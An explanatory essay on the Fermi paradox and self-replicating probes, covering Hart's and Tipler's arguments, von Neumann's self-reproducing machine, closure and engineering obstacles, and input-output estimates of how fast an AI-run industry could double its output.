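# AI-built self-replicating machines and the Fermi paradox

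## The Fermi paradox and the argument from self-replicating probes

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the galaxy's great age, which gave other civilisations ample time to spread through it, and the lack of any known trace of them. Its strongest version involves self-replicating probes, spacecraft that could build copies of themselves from the rock and ice of each planetary system they reached. The descendants of one such probe could visit every star in the Milky Way in a small fraction of the galaxy's lifetime. Since nobody has seen one, some scientists have concluded that no other civilisation has ever arisen here. For decades this argument rested on a hypothetical device, because no one has built a complete self-copying machine. Progress in artificial intelligence has now led some researchers to think that people could build one soon. If they are right, it becomes harder to explain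 why we haven't seen anyone else's.

A self-replicating machine is a physical system that uses raw materials and energy to make copies of itself without human labour, and whose copies can do the same. It may be a single robot or a complex of mines, smelters and workshops.

A self-replicating machine has to produce new hardware as well as copy its software, so an AI program that only copies itself from one computer to another does not qualify. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-copying systems, lists the worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988 among the first to spread widely over the internet. The worm ran only on computers that people had already built, and copying such a program does not create more of them.

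A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself there and sends them onward. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in theory how a machine could build its own copy. However, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever connected the idea with interstellar travel.

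### Fermi's question

The Fermi paradox goes back to a lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Eric Jones, who worked at the laboratory, wrote to the three surviving guests in 1984 and published their replies in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). He reported that all three remembered Fermi suddenly asking the question and had understood that he meant extraterrestrials. One of them, Herbert York, also recalled that Fermi made a series of estimates, from the number of Earthlike planets to the lifetime of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi then attributed their absence to the difficulty of the journey, its not being worth the effort, or civilisations dying out too soon.

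The phrase "Fermi paradox" came much later. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced it to a 1977 article by David Stephenson and argued that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of extraterrestrials. Gray is convincing about the phrase's origin but less so about Fermi's opinions, because the evidence for them is Fermi's closing remarks, which York remembered only hazily and had told Jones to discount. The argument now named after Fermi comes from two later writers, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler.

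The argument rests on the galaxy being much older than the time a probe would need to cross it. The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows how large a head start other civilizations could have had. Earth is 4.54 billion years old, and astronomers know of rocky planets around stars that formed about 11 billion years ago. If evolution on one of those planets had proceeded at the same pace as on Earth, a technological civilization would have appeared there some 6.5 billion years ago, before Earth existed.

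### Three kinds of silence

"The silence" means that no one has yet found signals, artefacts or large engineering works made by anyone but humans. These are separate kinds of evidence, and people have searched for some much more thoroughly than others.

The search for signals, the best known, is far from complete. Radio astronomers can listen from the ground between roughly 1 and 10 gigahertz. By Gray's count, surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of that range by 2000, and closer studies of 800 chosen stars had covered 2 gigahertz by 2004. Later searches have added to those totals. But most surveys point at each spot for only minutes and would miss a transmitter that is usually off.

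Visitors might have left objects or traces, called artefacts, in the Solar System. Around 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas searched the points near the Earth and Moon where a probe could most easily hold its position, and found nothing. Most other places remain unexamined. In Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, the physicist Gregory Matloff notes that people have examined only two of the some 100 million objects in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Visitors might also have left waste. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), Ellery suggests that extensive clay deposits on asteroids could be the residue of old mining and chemical processing.

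Large engineering works would be visible from much farther away. A civilisation that used the light of all its galaxy's stars would have to radiate that energy as heat, and Universe Today notes that astronomers have not found this glow. No one has seen a galaxy being dismantled either, which Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, counts as further evidence that humans are alone.

A self-replicating probe need not broadcast anything or re-engineer a galaxy. The argument from such probes therefore rests mostly on the fact that no artefacts have been found, and the search for small or hidden ones has hardly begun.

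### Hart's settlers and Tipler's machines

Hart (1975) made the argument before anyone centred it on machines. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* starts from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. Hart reasoned that if such beings existed elsewhere in the galaxy, they would in time have learned to travel through space and colonised the galaxy, as people colonised the Earth. Because they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

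Most of the paper deals with rival explanations of Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth. Some people thought the journey too hard, but Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship that turned a third of its fuel's energy into motion could reach a tenth of light speed, and stop on arrival, if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Others proposed that extraterrestrials prefer contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart replied that any such explanation must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. A society that stays at home for 100,000 years may later decide to travel, and other societies may never have wanted to stay at home.

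Hart also doubted that travellers had simply not had time to reach Earth. He estimated that expeditions spreading at a tenth of light speed would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony paused before sending out its own. He rounded this up to 2 million years and divided the galaxy's age into 5,000 such intervals. For travellers to still be on their way, the first spacefaring species would have had to emerge only after about 5,000 intervals, and humans within one more. He added that if visitors had come and gone, one would still have to explain why none of them ever stayed. He concluded that humans are probably the first civilisation in the galaxy, and that a long search for radio messages would probably waste time and money.

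Hart imagined living settlers who would sleep through the voyage or raise generations on board. In 1980 the physicist Tipler replaced them with what he called "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level". A universal constructor is a machine that can make any device, given the materials and a program. It would reach a star, build copies of itself from local material and launch them towards the nearest stars, where each copy would do the same. In a passage that Gray quotes, Tipler wrote that such a machine could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of the day. In his later paper, he gave 100 million years for existing rockets and a few million for probes travelling at a tenth of light speed. The gap between his two figures for ordinary rockets hardly matters, since even 300 million years is about 3 per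 cent of the galaxy's age.

Replacing settlers with machines removed several difficulties in Hart's version. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, saw the purpose of the change as avoiding the expense and fragility of human-like crews. According to the passages of Tipler's paper reproduced by Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, the launching civilisation pays for only enough probes to be sure that one copies itself elsewhere, and the rest cost it nothing. A probe also would not go out of date on the way, because its makers could radio it the plans for newer devices.

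Before Tipler, the computer scientist Michael Arbib had proposed a self-replicating probe in 1974, and Freitas had worked out the engineering of one in 1980. Freitas and Merkle credit Tipler with the inference that such probes would be everywhere by now if anyone existed to build them, so their absence is evidence that nobody does. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, points out that the probes make the paradox worse by shortening the time needed to fill the galaxy, but that it would remain formidable even if the probes proved unfeasible.

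### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, Tipler's argument runs as follows.

1. It is possible to build a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials of an ordinary planetary system.
2. A civilisation like ours would soon build one.
3. Such probes would cross the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed.
4. If older civilisations existed, at least one of them would have launched such probes.
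5. If the probes had reached the Solar System, we would have noticed.

We have noticed nothing, so no one launched them.

If self-replicating probes are fast and we could hardly miss them, their absence shows that nobody in the galaxy launched any long ago. Tipler argued for the stronger conclusion that there was nobody to launch them. That conclusion also requires that such machines are possible, that civilisations build them early in their history, and that at least one civilisation would choose to send them. Later sections test each premise.

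Ellery, a space engineer, defends the early premises by arguing that humans are already developing self-replication technology and that, since there is no reason to think humans exceptional, any other technological species must have done so too. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he cites electric motors that his group has 3D-printed and that engineers might one day make from asteroid or lunar material. One species is a small sample, and a printed motor is far from a machine that copies itself. Building a complete self-replicating machine would nonetheless show that one is possible.

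The claim that someone would launch probes requires only one willing civilisation among all that have existed. Tipler thought almost any motive would be enough, including curiosity and the wish to find company. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that advanced civilisations might avoid building such probes because runaway copies would endanger the whole galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes that danger seriously and proposes a middle course, in which AI-run industry spreads between stars under limits on replication and in forms that are hard to see. If civilisations expand that way, the weak point of the argument is its last premise, that we would notice. Gray also casts doubt on this premise by pointing out that two hundred years ago people could have said of dinosaurs that they were not here.

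### Weighing an absence

A deductive proof needs premises that are certain, and none of these is. Freitas, in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), called the argument a logical fallacy, partly on the ground that the observational record does not support it. But uncertain premises can still make a conclusion more probable, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

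The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a woman is away from home one day in ten, so the odds that she is away today are 1 to 9. In the evening, a neighbour sees that her windows are dark. They are dark on nine evenings in ten when she is away (a timer sometimes switches on a lamp) and on one evening in ten when she is at home. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, which raises the probability that she is away to 50 per cent. Dark windows at noon would be much weaker evidence, because at that hour they are always dark when she is away and dark nine times in ten when she is at home. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and the probability that she is away rises only from 10 to 11 per cent.

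If nobody ever launched a self-replicating probe, we would almost certainly find none. How strongly finding none counts against a launch therefore depends on how likely it would be if somebody had launched them. If that probability is one in a hundred, because the probes would have covered the Moon with factories, finding none multiplies the odds against a launch by about a hundred. If it is nine in ten, because a probe might be the size of a car and lie in the Kuiper Belt, finding none multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. Both probabilities are illustrations, and much of the dispute over the Fermi paradox is about which is nearer the truth.

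### Why AI enters the argument

Tipler's constructor had to match human intelligence, which no computer did in 1980, and in his later paper he still allowed a century or so for computers to reach that level. The constructor needed this intelligence because a system that copies itself light years from the nearest engineer has to adapt its designs to unfamiliar ores, schedule thousands of operations, and find and repair its own faults. AI could do that design and control work. The threshold usually given is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost.

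Several economists and forecasters now treat self-replication as a likely result of advanced AI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects robots to proliferate and infers from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, equate the full automation of production with machines that can replicate themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI first directing human workers, and robots then taking over the physical labour, including making more robots.

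These forecasts bear directly on the early premises, though none of them is about aliens. If people build self-replicating machines within decades of building capable AI, it becomes harder to explain the silence by saying that older civilisations found the task impossible. Kipping names AI, along with 3D printing and commercial spaceflight, among the developments that have revived interest in Hart's and Tipler's reasoning. But a self-replicating machine needs more than intelligence. An AI that can design a smelter still has to get one built, along with the motors, bearings and computer chips that run it.

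## What a self-replicating machine needs, and what has been built

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, but he assumed that the parts had already been made. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple components and asked what it would need to assemble another like itself. His colleague Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, and they were published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

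Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines that equal or surpass them. He was trying to explain why a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, while living things have offspring as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts.

### Von Neumann's scheme, step by step

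His self-copying machine has four components.

- The constructor follows a coded description of a machine, picks the right parts out of its surroundings and joins them together.
- The copier duplicates the description without acting on it.
- The controller switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order.
- The description lists the steps for building a constructor, a copier and a controller. Von Neumann pictured it as a chain of rigid links, on which a side link stands for 1 and a missing side link for 0.

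The machine reproduces in three steps.

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the description into two identical ones.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller from one of these descriptions and uses it up as it goes.
3. The controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The new machine can now reproduce in the same way. The parent has passed on its description, so, as Burks noted, the copier has to make three copies of the description if the parent is to be able to reproduce again.

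The machine thus uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it. If the machine never copied the description, its offspring would have all its working parts but no instructions, and so could not reproduce. Including the description in itself would not solve this, because it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Copying avoids this regress because the copier can duplicate the text without interpreting it.

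Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann described this arrangement four years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

He also explained why the machine doesn't copy itself by inspecting its own parts. The parts connect in every direction, so an inspector would struggle even to keep track of which ones it had already checked, whereas a copier can follow a chain link by link.

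The description may include an extra device, which the machine then makes along with each copy of itself. A random error in the description of this device passes to all later generations, but an error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann used such inheritable changes to distinguish self-reproduction from crystal growth, which also produces more of the same structure.

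Von Neumann's constructor could build any machine from the available parts, which is more than replication needs. Freitas and Merkle quote a critic who calls this universality "absurdly overkill."

Von Neumann acknowledged that by starting from finished parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also set aside the supply of fuel and energy. A machine on an asteroid, or in a desert on Earth, would have no supply of finished parts.

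### Closure

Engineers use the term closure for the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a system can supply for its own copies. A system has to pass five tests to reach full closure, or 100 per cent.

- Materials: it can find and refine every substance that its copies contain.
- Parts: it can turn those substances into every component, including the components of its own tools.
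- Energy: its power source yields enough for all of this work, including the building of the copy's power source.
- Instructions: it can store, copy and carry out everything that a human operator would otherwise have to tell it.
- Assembly: it can put the parts together into a copy that works.

Freitas and Merkle point out that a system with full closure can still take in sunlight and ore from outside, as long as it gathers them by itself.

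Materials closure depends on what the local rock contains. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on self-replicating factories, measured it with an extraction ratio, the mass of rock that a system must process for each kilogram of machinery it makes:

extraction ratio = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the rock × fraction that refining recovers)

If copper makes up 5 per cent of a machine and 0.01 per cent of the rock, and refining recovers half of it, each kilogram of machine requires 0.05 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5) = 1,000 kilograms of rock. If iron makes up 60 per cent of the same machine and 10 per cent of the rock, and refining recovers four-fifths of it, the iron requires only 7.5 kilograms of rock per kilogram of machine. A refinery that takes all its elements from the same rock must process enough for the element that requires the most, so replacing the copper with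 aluminium could save more digging than any improvement to the iron furnace. Designers therefore try to use few elements, and common ones.

Closure of parts is harder to calculate, because every tool that engineers add to fill a gap has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if each round of tools adds fewer new parts than the round before. Otherwise the list of parts never ends, and no finite factory can copy itself. If a factory cannot make 1,000 of its parts, and each round adds half as many new parts as the one before, the total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000 parts. If each round adds nine-tenths as many, the total is 10,000. Freitas and Zachary left the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" as an open question. They added that a factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

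A system that falls slightly short of full closure can still grow, but only as fast as somebody supplies the rest. A 100-tonne system with 95 per cent closure by mass needs 5 tonnes of imports for each copy, so each doubling takes twice the imports of the one before. The first doubling takes 5 tonnes, the tenth, from 512 systems to 1,024, takes 2,560 tonnes, and all ten together take 5,115 tonnes. If imports stay at 50 tonnes a year, the owners gain ten systems a year however many they already have. A fixed stock of 100 tonnes is enough for 20 copies, after which growth stops. At 99 per cent closure, the same stock would be enough for 100 copies.

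Partial closure is still valuable when things must be shipped a long way, since at 95 per cent each tonne of imports yields 20 tonnes of machinery. But a percentage by mass is a poor measure of how hard the missing parts are to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine for making microchips weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. To make its last few grams of chips, a factory may need tonnes of extra equipment, and then a way to make that equipment too. Engineers call the small, difficult items that a system must import "vitamin parts", and chips are usually the main ones.

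### Four hard cases

The table applies the five tests to systems that copy themselves in some sense.

| System | Materials | Parts | Energy | Instructions | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthetic bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RepRap 3D printer | No | Under half | No | No | No |
| World economy | With human labour | With human labour | With human labour | With human labour | With human labour |
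| Robot factory that buys its chips | No | Some | No | Partly | Mostly |

Photosynthetic bacteria use sunlight to build themselves out of water, air and dissolved minerals. They meet every requirement for a self-replicating machine except that they are organisms and nobody built them. Some more complex organisms meet fewer of the requirements. Humans, unlike most other vertebrates, cannot make their own vitamin C, and Freitas and Merkle cite this as the classic case of self-replication without full materials closure.

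RepRap is a desktop 3D printer designed to print parts for more printers. Adrian Bowyer founded the project at the University of Bath in 2005. According to *Von Neumann Probes* (2026), an essay on a personal website, the printer can make about half of its own structural parts. Its owner must buy the motors, the electronics and the extruder, which melts and deposits the plastic, so closure for the whole printer must be lower than half. The owner also buys the plastic and assembles the new printer.

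An economy is the strongest evidence that full closure of materials and parts is possible. Freitas and Merkle quote the argument that the factories of the United States must together be able to make more factories, or the existing ones could not have been built. Every country imports some machinery, so the world economy, which imports none, is a safer example. Freitas and Merkle would call such an economy self-replicating even with people in charge. But a self-replicating machine has to work without human labour, and an economy would meet that condition only if machines it had built replaced all its workers.

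Making a complicated product from raw materials is not enough either. Ford began building its River Rouge complex near Detroit in 1918. The plant took in iron ore, coal and rubber, made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines, and assembled them into finished cars. It had nearly full closure for cars, but it did not produce other car factories.

The same distinction applies to robots that build robots, an idea more than forty years old. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots under the supervision of 100 people. A conventional factory with the same output would have needed many times as many people. If such a plant buys its steel, chips and machine tools, however, it has automated most of its assembly and little else. Humanoid robots on a production line for humanoid robots likewise replace some of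 the assembly workers, but the factory still has to buy everything it bought before.

### What people have built

A NASA study, reproduced in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), ranks self-replicating systems by capability. The simplest system copies itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies. The next also makes something useful. More advanced systems copy themselves from feedstock, such as metal powder or bar, and the most advanced need only raw materials.

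Inventors have achieved only the simplest kind of self-replication, in which a device assembles copies of itself from ready-made parts. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose designed wooden blocks with hooks and latches that, when shaken, joined up into copies of an existing arrangement. Later engineers made robots that assembled copies of themselves from prefabricated modules. Borgue and Hein (2020) reviewed this work in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* and found that all existing self-replicating hardware assembled itself from components that people had supplied. Von Neumann had foreseen the weakness of such demonstrations, warning that "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it" if the parts are too large and too capable.

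Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from feedstock, though Ellery's group at Carleton University in Ottawa is working towards one. Ellery reasons that mining robots, refineries and 3D printers are all arrangements of electric motors and control electronics, so a system that could print those could, in principle, print the rest. He reports in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the group's prototype 3D-printed motor had wound coils and that people did some of the assembly. The group has also used a lens to melt aluminium alloy and laid the molten metal directly on silicone plastic. A printer must be able to lay metal on plastic to make anything that combines wires with insulation. Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue*, a summary of a talk by Ellery, adds that the laboratory has extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and printed it into hardware.

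These are separate steps. The motor is not yet made of metal from the simulated soil, and no printed motor drives a printer that prints more motors.

Borgue and Hein asked how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with the technology of 2020. Their design weighs about 70 kilograms. A robotic arm scoops metal powder from an asteroid, a 5-kilogram printer shapes the powder into parts with an organic binder, and the arm assembles them. Each copy would contain 47 kilograms of new parts and 23 kilograms from a store that the first probe brought from Earth, which Borgue and Hein round to 70 per cent closure. The store includes the computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and wiring.

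The designers could have printed the electronics as well, but the printers that do this weigh more than 100 kilograms each. Carrying one would more than double the weight of the probe, which would then need a way to copy that printer too. Borgue and Hein avoided this regress, which Freitas and Zachary had described, by importing the electronics. Their probe would become cheaper to launch than a fleet of ordinary ones only after about 17 copies. Raising closure to 75 per cent would reduce that to 7, and 90 per cent would reduce it to 4. These figures leave out development, which would probably cost more for the self-copying design.

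They judged complete self-replication infeasible with the AI and 3D printing of the time. AI was the most prominent constraint. No system could then run a large mine and factory without help, so they kept the probe small enough for people on Earth to manage. That constraint has loosened a good deal since 2020. The weight of a printer that can make solar cells is also a problem, and better software reduces it only if it leads to better printers.

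### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, who trained as a metallurgist and made his career in industrial process engineering, thinks most writing about self-replicating probes passes over the hardest step in one sentence, which says that the probe "mines local material and builds a copy". *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) lists what that sentence leaves out.

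The useful elements in ordinary rock are thinly spread and have to be concentrated before refining. This poses little difficulty on Earth, where engineers let heavy grains settle or float minerals in water, but an asteroid has almost no gravity and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields could do some of the sorting, but no one has shown this at industrial scale in weightlessness, and Marinko expects both to work poorly on fine, clinging dust. A reader suggested spinning the factory to imitate gravity, which would help grains settle.

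Refining poses the same problem everywhere. Most metal occurs as oxide, and removing the oxygen usually takes a hot, corrosive reaction inside a vessel. The vessel needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to be made in a furnace that needs a lining too. Readers proposed doing without the vessel by suspending the metal in a magnetic field and heating it with an electric coil. In a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepted this for melting nickel-iron, which some asteroids contain as metal, but replied that it does not remove oxygen from an oxide and that the coil needs insulated wire. He also considered a method that the Swedish company Höganäs uses to make iron powder without melting, but it runs in long tunnel furnaces, which also have linings. He accepted an estimate that the problem would take a decade or two to solve and treated it as a research task, so it is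 more a reason to expect self-replicating machines later than to think them impossible.

Marinko's point about purity is a bigger problem for simple designs. Steelmakers try to keep specks of oxide out of steel because a speck a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a bearing under constant load. In weak gravity, he argues, steel and molten rock may freeze together instead of separating. Abundant solar power would make it easy to melt the mixture, but it wouldn't make the steel any cleaner.

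The last few per cent of a machine's mass consists of chips, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation. Marinko attributes to the NASA study the often-repeated figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure, the share of its own mass that a system can make. But Freitas, who co-edited that study, and Merkle trace the figure to earlier work on space factories that were not meant to replicate. It is therefore poor evidence that a self-replicating factory could reach 90 per cent, and no evidence about the last 4 per cent.

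### Ellery's alternatives, and the problem of chips

Ellery published his main proposals in 2022, four years before Marinko wrote, and they cover much of the same ground. His central idea is to design the machine around what it can easily make. He drew up a short list of materials that would serve every function in a self-replicating system, including iron, aluminium, nickel, tungsten, glass, ceramics and silicone. Using fewer materials reduces the number of mines and refining processes the system needs.

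Ellery and Marinko nearly agree on insulation. Ellery would replace the oil-based plastics used on Earth with glass, ceramics or silicone plastic. Marinko objects that glass and ceramics are brittle and heavy, and that fine wire would need quite different coating processes. He also doubted that a probe could find enough carbon for plastics, until readers pointed out that some meteorites are 3 to 5 per cent organic matter, though concentrating it would still take work. Steel purity remains a problem even with a short list of materials and a supply of carbon.

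They disagree more sharply about chips. A modern chip plant needs tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and Marinko says he has no idea how to shrink one to fit in a probe. Ellery proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, the switches used in early computers, which need only a handful of materials: a coated tungsten cathode, a nickel grid and anode, nickel-iron wiring, and a glass or ceramic shell. Because tubes are bulky, he would arrange them as analogue neural networks, which calculate with continuous electrical signals. As of 2022, his group had not yet printed a tube.

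Vacuum tubes could plausibly run motors and simple controls, but running an advanced AI on them would be far harder. Von Neumann took about 5,000 tubes as typical of a computer in his day. He calculated that for such a machine to run seven hours between errors, each tube could fail only once in 10 trillion operations. An AI chip today has tens of billions of transistors. A self-replicating machine that makes its own tubes but depends on advanced AI would therefore have to import its AI chips, and the stock of chips would limit how many copies could be made. Marinko expects a probe to carry its computer as a "vitamin part", one it cannot make itself.

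The difficulty is much smaller for an AI-run industry on Earth, where chip plants and their suppliers already exist. The industry would have to automate and expand them, which is easier than fitting a chip plant into a spacecraft.

A robotic arm that builds things by placing molecules one at a time might also remove the problem. The engineer Eric Drexler has designed one of about 4 million atoms, but nobody has built it. Freitas and Merkle calculate that such an arm could make its own mass of machinery in about four seconds, whereas a chip-making machine needs 24 days to make its own mass of chips.

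### In what sense no replicator exists

Several of Marinko's readers argued that machines should be able to copy themselves because organisms already do so without an engineer. He replied that biology makes replication easy by giving up precision and speed. Cells make no bearings and need no pure silicon. They tolerate errors, lose most of their offspring and rely on natural selection over billions of years, whereas a probe has to produce a specified machine to fine tolerances within decades.

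This is right about precision but only partly right about speed, since some bacteria divide every 20 minutes. Their design took billions of years to evolve, but engineers or capable AI might supply a design much faster than natural selection did. Cells therefore prove that matter can copy itself with full closure, quickly and from simple ingredients, but not that a system of furnaces, motors and chips can do it, because cells contain none of those things.

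No complete accounting for such a system exists, even on paper. Marinko says he knows of no study that has worked through each process step in the refining chain. In July 2026 he announced Project Hephaistos, which is meant to do this for an imaginary probe and to list by mass every component the probe cannot make.

Cells have replicated for billions of years, but no machine or group of machines has ever turned raw materials into a working copy of itself without human labour, let alone a copy that could do the same again. The world's factories can make more factories, but people run them. Laboratory robots have assembled copies of themselves from modules that people made.

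## How fast an AI-run industry could copy itself

To replace the people who run the world's factories, AI would have to control physical work, such as driving excavators, tending furnaces, fitting bearings and scheduling it all. It would also have to design machines and processes that need less material or less time.

Industry could copy itself with the machines it has now if AI controlled them, and better designs would make the copying faster. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise economic growth dramatically on its own, while automating research might not. Estimates of the doubling time, the time a self-replicating system takes to double in size, are about one to two years if AI only controls existing machines, and range from months down to days if designs also improve.

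Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI will be able to control robots well once it can do every job that people do remotely. Industrial arms have exceeded human strength and precision for over half a century, but somebody had to program each motion in advance. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through them. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work under competent control, but weaker evidence that AI can provide that control. The robots Binder cites can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than commissioning a smelter.

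### Von Neumann's growth rate

Von Neumann's self-copying machine used ready-made parts, but he had already studied an economy that has to make all its own inputs. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, he published this work in German in 1937, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). In his model, industries make every good out of other goods, and owners reinvest everything beyond what the workers need to live on. He assumed that the supply of labour could grow without limit. That is unrealistic for people, who take some twenty years to raise, but reasonable for robots built in factories. The fastest steady rate at which such an economy can expand is its von Neumann growth rate.

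In a hypothetical economy with two products, steel and machines, each machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a workshop uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. If the economy has 100 machines, 50 in mills and 50 in workshops, the mills make 500 tonnes of steel and the workshops turn it into 50 new machines. The next year there are 150 machines, again split equally, and the workshops build 75 more. The economy grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles about every 1.7 years. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 10 of the first 50 new ones are replacements, so growth falls to 40 per cent and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years.

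An economy also needs the right mix of machines before it can reach its von Neumann rate. Suppose 80 of the 100 machines are in mills and nobody can move them. The mills make 800 tonnes of steel, but the 20 workshop machines can use only 200, so the economy grows by 20 per cent. If the owners put the 20 new machines into workshops, the workshops make 40 more the next year. If those go into workshops too, there are 80 machines in each place, and the economy then grows at the full 50 per cent.

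Delays also slow growth. If every new machine waits an extra year before it starts work, the economy grows by 37 per cent a year instead of 50. The same delay slows a faster-growing economy more. One that would otherwise quadruple every year would grow only 2.3-fold a year.

For a real economy, the same bookkeeping applies to each product:

output = amount used up by industry + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

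In the example with wear, the line for machines is 50 = 0 + 10 + 0.4 × 100. The von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate at which the lines for all products balance.

### Binder's estimate for American industry

Binder did this calculation with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. He used the 398 industries for which the tables track both the industry and its product, and added figures for the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the details.

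He then replaced all labour with machines. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, because it hardly ever stops. An AI server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. Production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The table gives results for plants that run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, except for realistic maintenance stops. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

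| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace all labour | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Same, but robots cost, and computing needs are, ten times as high | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Robots at the original cost; mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Same, with delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
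| Same, and people consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, without delays | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of storage replaces fossil fuels, without delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Robots have little effect on how fast the economy can grow. A $30,000 robot earning $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, and robot-making accounts for only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Ordinary equipment sets the limit. Construction rises from 5 to 20 per cent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent.

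The best evidence for the method is a 1945 projection by Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis. He used his tables to estimate how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting an economy that still ran on human labour. Binder applies the method to one in which machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold, a change nobody has seen an economy make. He did find similar growth rates for other rich countries, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

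Energy is a more serious constraint than metals. Binder estimates that lower-grade ores of copper, iron and other metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. But quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Solar and nuclear power need more equipment for each unit of energy, so an economy that relied on them would grow more slowly. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable solar supply, so a solar economy built with current technology would probably take longer than 1.5 years to double.

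Chips have much longer supply chains than steel. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling advanced chip output every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding more. He acknowledged that he had not investigated this in detail.

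Chips could limit growth even though they are a small share of the cost. An economy could stall for lack of a product that accounts for 1 per cent of its spending, just as a self-replicating machine would stall without its chips. Binder tests a case where computing needs are ten times higher, which allows for expensive chips but not for a limit on how fast they can be made. The amount of computing needed is also uncertain. He assumes that a petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, is enough to match a human brain, but the plausible range of the estimate he relies on spans a factor of 10,000.

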